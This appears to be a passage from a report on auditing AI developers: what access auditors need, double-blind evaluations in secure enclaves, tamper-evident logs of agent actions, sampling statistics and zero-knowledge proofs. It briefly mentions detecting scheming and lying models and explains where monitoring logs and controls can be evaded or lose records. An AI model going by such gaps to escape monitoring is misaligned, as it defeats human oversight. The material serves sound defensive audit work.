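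Apollo plans to run these assessments itself, and it says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Its proposal gives reasons to try the assessments, but there are no results yet to show that they work. Process reviews would be worthwhile even if Apollo is wrong about scheming, because they provide evidence of how a company responds to warnings.

### Five claims and the access they need

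The table gives the least access that allows a meaningful test of each claim, assuming that the company has not falsified its records.

| Claim | Least access needed | What the auditor does | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a class of request | Black-box | Sends many versions of the request and tries known ways round the safeguards | That untried wordings and new attacks would also fail |
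| The tested model is the deployed one | Grey-box access to the tested model, plus an ordinary customer account | Checks whether the public service's answers fit the tested model's probabilities | That the company doesn't recognise the auditor's account |
| The company withheld no test result | Outside-the-box: raw results, computing records and interviews | Compares the tests that staff ran with those in the report | That the computing records show every test |
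| Internal monitoring covers all agents | Outside-the-box: the monitor's log and a separate record of agents' activity | Picks sessions from the separate record and looks for them in the log | That the separate record is complete |
| Management acted on warnings | Outside-the-box: dated warnings, decision records and interviews, plus a way to test the fix | Follows each warning to a decision, then checks that the change took effect | That staff wrote their warnings down or will talk about them |

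Even unlimited access to the weights would do little to help an auditor check the last three claims. If the company may have falsified its records, the auditor would need the methods of AAL-4 to settle those claims.

An auditor can test the second claim without a copy of the model. The earlier test for substituted models needed a copy to calculate how surprising each answer was. An auditor with grey-box access could instead get the probabilities from the company's interface, if the interface accepts text the auditor supplies. A dishonest company could still use one model to answer the auditor's safety tests and another to calculate the probabilities. The check is also impossible for a model that the company uses only internally, because there are no public answers to compare.

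A fairly small sample can be enough to test the claim about monitoring. Suppose the auditor picks 300 sessions at random from network records and finds all of them in the monitor's log. If the monitor covered only 99% of sessions, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The auditor could reasonably conclude that the monitor covers at least about 99% of the sessions in the network records. One missing session would disprove the claim that the monitor covers every session.

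### Leaks, cost and delay

Deeper access creates risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and that leaked notes on how to defeat a safety filter would help attackers. Some combinations of data are more dangerous than they appear. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to do much harm, but that certain calculations combining weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights.

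Companies can reduce these risks without refusing access. They can let auditors work on site, or they can run the auditors' tests themselves on a model the auditors cannot copy. Technical methods can also protect both sides' secrets. Other industries already admit inspectors to sensitive sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to check nuclear facilities.

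Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. That comparison is only partly convincing. A company chooses and supervises its employees, while an auditor who works for several AI companies might carry knowledge between them without meaning to. The risk of leaks justifies strict conditions on access, and sometimes a refusal to share a particular item, but not limiting all outsiders to sending queries.

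Cost and delay are more serious for tests that must happen just before release. Company staff have to support the evaluators, and a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version. Training-run assessments largely avoid this problem because evaluators can work while training continues. Auditors can also examine matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, at another time of year.

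A stronger objection is that many claims don't need deep access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which represented its computing power.

The auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates more than access to the internals did, which makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs. In a second task, the auditors had to detect when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the internals was decisive in this task, and access to the layers closest to the input helped most.

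In the third task, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer provided most of the benefit. For kinds of lies the auditors had not seen in training, more access did not always help, but using a larger auditor did.

These results set only a minimum for what auditors can achieve with given resources, because better methods may exist, and the classifiers in the fairness test took just five numbers as input. The results still give companies and regulators some room to negotiate. A regulator who wants to know only whether a bank approves two groups at similar rates could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to the model's internals, if they had another way to check that the answers were genuine.

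## Testing a confidential model with confidential questions

An evaluator who tests a closed model usually sends questions through the company's interface, so the company can read them. This may spoil the test, because the company might deliberately train its next model on the questions, or its engineers might accidentally include them in the training data with other logged conversations.

Suppose a model answers 80% of an evaluator's 1,000 questions safely. Then 300 of the questions leak, and the company trains the model to answer all of those safely without improving its answers to the rest. The model will now score 86%:

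measured score = true score + share leaked × (1 − true score)

The model's failure rate appears to have fallen from 20% to 14%, but the model is no safer on questions it has not seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a study in which leaks inflated scores more when more material had leaked and when the model was larger.

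The evaluator could keep the questions secret by running the model on their own machines, but the company would then have to hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict using sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

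P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The model's owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting any secrets. The obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, but that reveals the questions, which the owner may not need to see.

Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves be dangerous, which is another reason to hide them. The evaluator may also need to hide how they will score the answers. If a company knows that the score depends only on the share of dangerous requests its filter blocks, it can make the filter block almost everything. Volkswagen relied on detailed knowledge of the official test to cheat, since its software looked for the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure expected during the test.

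Some companies promise not to keep certain customers' queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, evaluated OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Secrecy can also make a test worse. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the owner often knows best how to test its model, but think evaluators could get most of that benefit from better access and information. That seems right when the questions are kept secret, since a company can explain its model's quirks without seeing the questions. It is less convincing when the method is kept secret, because a mistake in it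 might be obvious only to the company's engineers.

Other methods protect only part of what needs hiding. In an oblivious audit, the provider sees every question in a larger set but doesn't know which answers the auditor reads. Proposals based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, have so far protected the model but left the audit visible to the provider. A neutral third party could hold both the model and the questions, but the two sides would have to agree on one, and the provider would have to give up some control. A secure enclave is an attempt to use a machine in place of that third party.

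### How a secure enclave works

Someone who rents a computer from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider not to read their data or run a different program from the one they asked for. A secure enclave is protected hardware designed to prevent both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. If the provider's staff removed the memory and examined it, they would find only scrambled data.

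This encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it out. Users therefore need to know which program is running, and they can check this through hardware attestation. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs a statement containing all the hashes, and each user compares them with the ones they expect before sending any data. The statement must also include a new random number supplied by the user, so the provider can't reuse a statement from before it changed the software.

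A matching hash shows that the software is a particular file, but not what the file does. To find that out, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the same file. Developers can allow this confirmation by providing a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical result. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer for the lowest layers, whose code is secret.

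Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these guarantees, but they acknowledge that a flaw in any layer of the software could also break the guarantees. The hardware can have flaws too. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post proposing other uses for enclaves, notes that some enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

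### Running a double-blind evaluation

Enclaves protect a user from the cloud provider, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two users from each other. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each submit their balance. The program would output who is richer and delete the numbers.

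An evaluation is harder because some of the code may be secret as well. The company may not want to show how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to show how they grade the answers. Each would then have to approve a program they can't fully read.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data over a network, so the evaluator knows that the company's hidden code can't send the questions out, even without seeing how the company has combined the operations.

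The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares its model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for grading.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts the agreed software. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to develop it with.
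5. Each side uploads its real material and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that any hidden passages use only the permitted operations, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side, or sides, they have chosen.

### The August 2026 pilot

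On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a company's closed model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two organisations separately tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

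The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handled the uploads and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

The model ran on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, inside a Google Cloud machine whose Intel processor encrypts its main memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and report no measurement from the pilot.

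AVERI took no payment for its evaluation. It encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to a summary by MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that two organisations had managed to run the procedure, but not how safe the model was.

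The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined ran that trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and neither partner put a real secret at risk. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential tests. The researcher running the evaluation could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

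The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck in 2026. Faster hardware would therefore do little to make these evaluations easier, but reusing approved code and contracts for later models would probably help.

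### What the evaluators still had to trust

AVERI could not check all of the software that runs Gemini unless Google's engineers rebuilt it using only open-source components. The project's members decided that this was too much work, so some of Google's own code stayed in the enclave. AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect that code nor confirm that it used only permitted operations.

This weakens the pilot's main claim. If the unchecked code had been able to copy the questions to somewhere Google could read them, the attestation would still have been accurate, because it would have certified the leaking program. There is no evidence that this happened, but Isaac and colleagues claim more than AVERI could check when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

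The operating system had a similar weakness. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But each build needs a private signing key, so an outsider can't reproduce the file and confirm that it came from the published code.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google owned the model, operated the cloud and helped check that the enclave was genuine. Enclaves are useful because a dishonest cloud provider should need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat, and that protection is weaker if the provider also helps verify the enclave. The evaluators could reduce their dependence on Google by using another company's cloud, as OpenMined did in its 2024 trial on Microsoft's cloud. Google would then have to trust the enclave to keep its weights from a competitor.

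*Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation. The paper openly acknowledges these weaknesses but reports no attempt to break into the enclave or extract the questions. A hostile test by an outside security team would be better evidence that the method works.

The pilot also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released more than a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 models. The largest models need many graphics processors that must exchange data over encrypted connections, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about a model's design.

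Some evidence suggests that testing larger models this way is feasible. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The model ran in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 processors. The evaluators could also read its activations, which AVERI did not do.

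The enclave's protections slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the evaluators used the tool that reads activations. The graphics processor normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions, but the tool can't work with such recordings. The central processor therefore has to send each instruction separately, and each trip across the encrypted link adds a delay. Giving up the recordings made another model about 3.6 times slower even without encryption, so much of the slowdown in this kind of white-box testing doesn't come from the enclave. These figures come from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid some of the delay.

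### What a signed result proves

If engineers fixed the weaknesses in the pilot, a double-blind evaluation could prove that particular code had run on particular inputs and produced a particular result, but not that the test was any good. MLCommons warns that a model that does well on AILuminate is not necessarily safe, because a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. The questions are artificial, and scores can differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour.

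Secrecy makes a poor test harder to notice, because outsiders can't read the questions and a company can't dispute the grade for an answer it hasn't seen. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. An evaluator could also publish old questions after replacing them, unless the questions themselves were dangerous.

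A signed result also doesn't prove that customers use the model that was in the enclave. The company chooses which weights to upload, and it could upload a more cautious version than the one it sells. The evaluator could record a hash of the tested weights, but would have to compare it with a hash of the weights that customers use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a system that lets users verify that they are talking to a model that passed its audit, and they have built a prototype. A company offering this would have to serve its customers from enclaves too, and even a 5% overhead would be expensive at that scale. The check would also have to cover the model's standing instructions and filters, because these can change how the same weights behave.

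Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a company from testing many variants and publishing only the best score, as Meta was allowed to do on Chatbot Arena. An enclave proves that a test took place but not that no others did, a distinction made in the post on auditing tools.

### Questions about data the auditor never sees

A simpler arrangement is possible when the auditor doesn't need to hide their questions. The auditor writes a program, and the company runs it on its private data and returns the answer. EleutherAI, an AI research group, demonstrated this with OpenMined on more than 200,000 training documents.

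The evaluator wanted to know whether the documents contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the common respiratory virus RSV. These were fairly harmless substitutes for the pathogens that a real audit might look for. Most of the documents came from the web, but EleutherAI had added a private collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute that had a lot of material about the three agents.

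EleutherAI first gave the evaluator mock data with the same structure as the real documents but none of their contents. The evaluator wrote a keyword search, tested it on the mock data and submitted it through PySyft. EleutherAI could then review the code, ask for changes and run it on the real documents. The search flagged roughly 60 of them. EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing a summary, and the evaluator never saw the real documents.

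The search worked best for "subtilis", where 79% of the documents it returned were relevant and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For "influenza", 21% of the returned documents were relevant and it found 57% of the relevant ones. The figures for "RSV" were 11% and 60%.

This was good enough to show that the dataset contained such material, but if a search of this quality found nothing, that would be poor evidence that a dataset contained none. If the search has a 60% chance of finding each relevant document, it will miss a single document 40% of the time and all of three documents about 6% of the time (0.4³), assuming the misses are independent. Even a few documents may matter, since EleutherAI notes that large models can learn effectively from very little material on a subject.

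EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, the auditor would not know how many documents the search had missed, so EleutherAI recommends measuring the search's performance on other data beforehand.

This arrangement protects the company much better than the auditor. The company reads the program, so it learns what the auditor is looking for, and it can refuse to run the program or hold back part of the answer. It could also remove the incriminating documents and run the search on the rest. EleutherAI acknowledges that it had not found a way to prove that a query had run as specified on the promised data.

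The post on auditing tools proposes an enclave for such queries. Both sides would sign a plan that specifies the data, the questions and the permitted answers. An openly available language model inside the enclave would read the company's records and release only what the plan allowed, perhaps a single yes or no each week. This would let an auditor ask questions that a keyword search can't answer, such as whether the company was training its model on the model's written reasoning.

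However, the company could test different wordings on its own copy of the language model until it found one that reliably fooled the model. The post suggests choosing at random among several models, so that the same wording would have to fool all of them. Its working prototype is only a demonstration, in which anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

An enclave could prove that the query ran on the file the company supplied. To know that the company had trained its model on that file, the auditor would also need a trustworthy record from before the audit began.

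## Audit interfaces and records that cannot be quietly changed

An auditor can use a record to settle a dispute about the past only if the company made it before the dispute began and the auditor has a reliable way to reach it. An audit interface is a defined channel through which an auditor can request records, run tests and confirm which version of a system they are examining. Without one, an auditor depends on company staff to find the right files and send them. Anthropic's staff were assembling such a file for METR when they found the transcripts that their own search had missed.

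### What an audit interface has to offer

When a company uses a monitor to watch its coding agents, an auditor needs a stable identifier for each version of the whole system, such as a hash of everything that affects its behaviour. A product name is not enough, because the company can change the model's standing instructions or the monitor's settings without changing the name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a company's claim that its deployed agent is the one it documented. To check this claim, an auditor needs identifiers for the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step.

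Readers need these identifiers too. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. People can apply that rule only if they know the system has changed. The company should also keep working copies of old versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that investigators of severe incidents may need access to the model version involved, running in the same environment as during the incident.

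The interface should list what the system logs and what it doesn't. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company seal and publish such a list before its agents start work. An investigator could then distinguish evidence the company never collected from evidence that has gone missing. But the list can include only the gaps the company knows about.

The auditor should choose which records to examine, and should choose them only once the company can no longer change them. If the log holds ten million numbered actions, the auditor might draw 300 numbers at random and ask for those entries. The company then can't substitute a session that makes it look better.

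The auditor should also be able to re-run the monitor on the chosen records and compare its verdicts with those in the log. This could expose a company that had switched the monitor off for a week and filled in the verdicts by hand. If the monitor is a language model, a few verdicts may change even if nobody has tampered with the log. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the rounded arithmetic most models use gives slightly different results depending on the software and on how many requests the machine processes together. One changed word can then alter everything the model writes after it. The log should therefore include the monitor's settings and random seed, and the auditor and the company should agree in advance how many changed verdicts they will accept.

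Finally, the interface should log the auditor's own requests. This log could help prove that the company refused to produce a record, or that the auditor did not browse through customers' files. For example, it could show that the auditor asked for 300 records and received 290, and the missing ten may be the ones with violations. The company could also study the requests to work out what the auditor suspects, so an outsider might hold the log until the audit ends.

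### Proposals and working systems

Some proposals for recording what AI systems do borrow from older industries. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) is a draft standard for event recorders in robots. Its references include a handbook on aircraft flight recorders and a standard for recorders in cars.

For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It also recommends audit interfaces that let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Such an interface would help a customer find out why an agent cancelled a booking, but an auditor needs to see many customers' sessions and the monitor's verdicts on them.

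*HANSARD* proposes a more detailed design, in which separate recorders capture every model call, tool call, message between agents, change to an agent's memory and task delegation. The recorders' signing keys sit in protected hardware, and nothing the agents write can influence the recorders. An investigator could replay an incident from the stored random seeds, model versions and tool responses, leaving out one agent's action to see whether the harm would still have happened. The agents' own explanations go into the record, but the investigator is not allowed to treat them as evidence of what caused the harm. Sardianos and colleagues have published an architecture and a research agenda, not a working system.

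*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a narrower design, for a public agency that uses a confidential model to help assess applications. Anyone with the record of an assessment and a few reference files could check that the agency used the approved model, prompt and scoring rules. They could also check that the model assessed the file the applicant submitted, that nobody changed its output, and that the record was made before any complaint about the result.

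Developers have built some of the recording tools. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a Python library that helps a reviewer trace a conclusion back to its evidence. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), records individual policy decisions made by AI systems and confirms that each record is in durable storage. It has no public service where outsiders could compare what the company had shown each of them. Both tools could supply evidence to an audit interface, but the company would still have to let the auditor choose records and re-run the monitor.

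### How a tamper-evident log works

Whoever controls an ordinary log can edit it. A tamper-evident log doesn't stop them, but it lets an outsider detect the edit. One common method arranges hashes of the entries in a structure called a Merkle tree. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

1. The company hashes each entry separately, which gives four hashes.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D.
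3. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them again. The final hash is the root of the tree.
4. It lodges the root with an outsider, such as the auditor or a regulator, who notes the date.

If H(x) is the hash of x, and ‖ means joining two values end to end, then:

root = H( H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ) ‖ H( H(C) ‖ H(D) ) )

Suppose the auditor later asks for entry C. The company supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair. They then join this to the combined hash of A and B, hash once more and compare the result with the lodged root. If the two match, C was in the log when the company lodged the root, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading A, B or D.

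The proof stays short even for a very large log, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash:

hashes in the proof = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

A proof for a log of about one million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. A log of ten million entries needs 24 hashes.

Suppose somebody changes an entry after the company has lodged the root, replacing "copied a password" with "read a file". The entry's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. The company can recalculate the whole tree, but the new root won't match the one the outsider holds. To make the altered entry pass, the company would have to find different data that produced the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a well-designed hash function. Deleting the entry wouldn't help, because the company would have nothing valid to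 produce when the auditor asked for it. A mismatch proves that the log has changed but not who changed it or why, and a damaged disk could also cause one.

The protection begins only when the company lodges the root. Staff could edit an entry undetected for up to three months if the company lodged roots quarterly, but for at most an hour if it lodged them hourly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records in a blockchain, a ledger of which many parties hold copies. A regulator's dated file would serve the same purpose if everyone trusted the regulator to keep it. Neither method helps once an intruder has taken over the logging software, because the software will hash the intruder's false entries like any others.

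The log also grows between roots, so the company has to show that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has standard methods for this. A dishonest company might keep two logs, giving the root of one to its auditor and the root of the other to a regulator. The auditor and regulator could discover this by comparing roots, which is easiest if the company has to publish them.

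Hashes can leak information when an entry has only a few possible values. If an entry must be either "flagged" or "passed", anyone who sees its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

Nakrani's library uses a hash chain, a simpler arrangement in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an early entry breaks every later link. But someone who controls the whole chain can recalculate the links, so an outsider still has to hold a recent hash.

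### Events that never entered the log

A Merkle log can prove that nobody has altered the entries since the company lodged the root, but not that the entries are complete. If an agent copies a password with a tool that the log doesn't cover, the log won't record it. Every proof the auditor requests will still be valid, because the root covers only the logged entries.

Zhao explains that under the international standard ISA 315, financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether the organisation recorded every event. A hash chain can't establish either, because it protects whatever its author chooses to write. Zhao wants auditors to test a log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write.

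Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records a log lost when several processes wrote to it at once. The log lost 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight, without warning. Such losses are a reason to doubt broad claims of completeness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence records as "complete by construction" because the system produces one for every decision. That can be true only of decisions that pass through the system, and only if it stores every record successfully.

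An independent counter can reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD*, each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 5,001 comes straight after 4,999, entry 5,000 is missing. The numbering can't reveal an action that never reached a recorder, and it fails if a dishonest company can renumber the entries before lodging the root. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a dishonest record-keeper within a single organisation. Investigators can only look for inconsistencies with other organisations' records. For example, if the cloud provider that runs a company's model billed it for ten million requests and the log contains 9.4 million, the company needs to explain the difference.

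Comparing individual records can show which events are missing or irregular. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a permit naming the recipient and the attachment before each email with an attachment goes out. The auditor has the agent's own log, a list of permits from the server that issues them, and a list of deliveries from the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

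For one email, the three records agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same address four seconds later. For a second email, the agent logged only that a user had clicked to confirm in its chat window, and the server has no permit for it. If the server's list is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. A third email can't be settled because the firm lost the server's records for that hour when it moved its storage.

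The agent doesn't write the permit list or the delivery list, so they are good evidence against a misbehaving agent. But the same firm runs all three systems, and a dishonest firm could alter or withhold records from any of them. Records from the recipients' mail servers would be better evidence against the firm, although an auditor might struggle to get them.

Auditors can also plant test events. They might arrange for an agent to open a decoy file containing a fake password, then look for the action in the log. This tests the monitor's recall as well as its coverage, since the action should also set off a flag. If a log loses 9.66% of its records at random, 30 planted events would reveal at least one loss about 95% of the time:

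1 − (1 − 0.0966)^30 ≈ 95%

The auditor should plant the events while the system is busy, because the losses in the experiment occurred when several processes wrote at once. On a quiet night, all 30 might stay in the log. The staff who run the log must also be unable to recognise the planted events, or they could take special care to record them. Even then, planted events can't test parts of the system that the auditor doesn't know about.

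### What a random sample can show

Once an auditor has reason to think that a log is nearly complete, they still can't read ten million entries, so they take a random sample. Suppose they examine 300 records and find no violation. If 1% of all records contained violations, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call the general formula the rule of three:

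highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of records examined

If a random sample of 300 records from ten million actions contains no violations, the true rate could still plausibly be 1%, or 100,000 violations. An audit report that gave only the sample result would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that violations were very rare. To limit the plausible number to 1,000, the auditor would need a clean sample of 30,000 records.

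The upper limit on the true violation rate rises to about 1.6%, or 160,000 violations, if one of the 300 sampled records contains a violation. If the sample appears clean but reviewers recognise only 70% of violations, the limit is about 1.4%.

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling where violations would do the most harm. Suppose 20,000 of the ten million actions involved passwords. If auditors checked a random 300 of those and found no violations, there would plausibly be at most about 200 violations among the 20,000. The sample would provide no evidence about the other 9.98 million actions.

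The auditor should draw the 300 numbers after the company lodges the root, from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery. If the company knew the numbers beforehand, it could alter only those entries to hide violations. The result covers only logged actions. If 600,000 actions were never logged, any number of them could be violations.

### Proving a result without showing the data

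So far, the auditor has had to see every record they check. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this by establishing a claim without revealing the data behind it. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they are different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she gives 20 correct answers in a row, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

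The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to an AI model's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then writes the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them all. The method spreads any false step across the whole proof, so a few random checks will almost certainly find it. The auditor learns that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question. Unlike hardware attestation, this doesn't depend on trusting a chip's manufacturer. In *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, South (2025) uses such proofs to show that a model with hidden weights achieved a stated result on a performance or fairness test.

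Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large language models. According to *DiFR* (2025), a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that they tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

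Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proofs take much less computation than its full size suggests. Even so, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary software running the model on the same text, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

Researchers have made different compromises between speed, secrecy and what they prove. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that checks only random samples of a model's calculation. The table compares it with FlashProve and Solberg's system, Sable.

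| System | What a proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Are the weights hidden? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, the one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second | Yes | Help Net Security, Solberg |
| Sable | Every token of a reply, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
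| FlashProve-Next | Random samples of the calculation | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | Intended, but not yet proved for this version | Song |

FlashProve is already fast enough for some evaluations. A multiple-choice test needs only one token per answer, so the default proof would suit it. If each of 1,000 questions filled the 1,024-token limit, proving all the answers would take about 2.6 hours on one processor. Checking them, at 17 seconds each, would take under five hours. But the company would see every question, so the method wouldn't replace a double-blind evaluation.

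An auditor could use the same method to re-run a confidential monitor. If the monitor were a model like Maverick and each record fitted within the 1,024-token limit, proving its verdicts would take about 47 minutes for 300 records and, on one processor, nearly three years for ten million. Real sessions with coding agents are often much longer than the limit, so FlashProve can't yet prove verdicts on most of them.

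Sable handles longer texts and also checks that the model chose its words by the stated rule, but each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits audits of models whose weights are already public. An auditor could re-run such a model instead, but Sable lets them check a reply in 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core.

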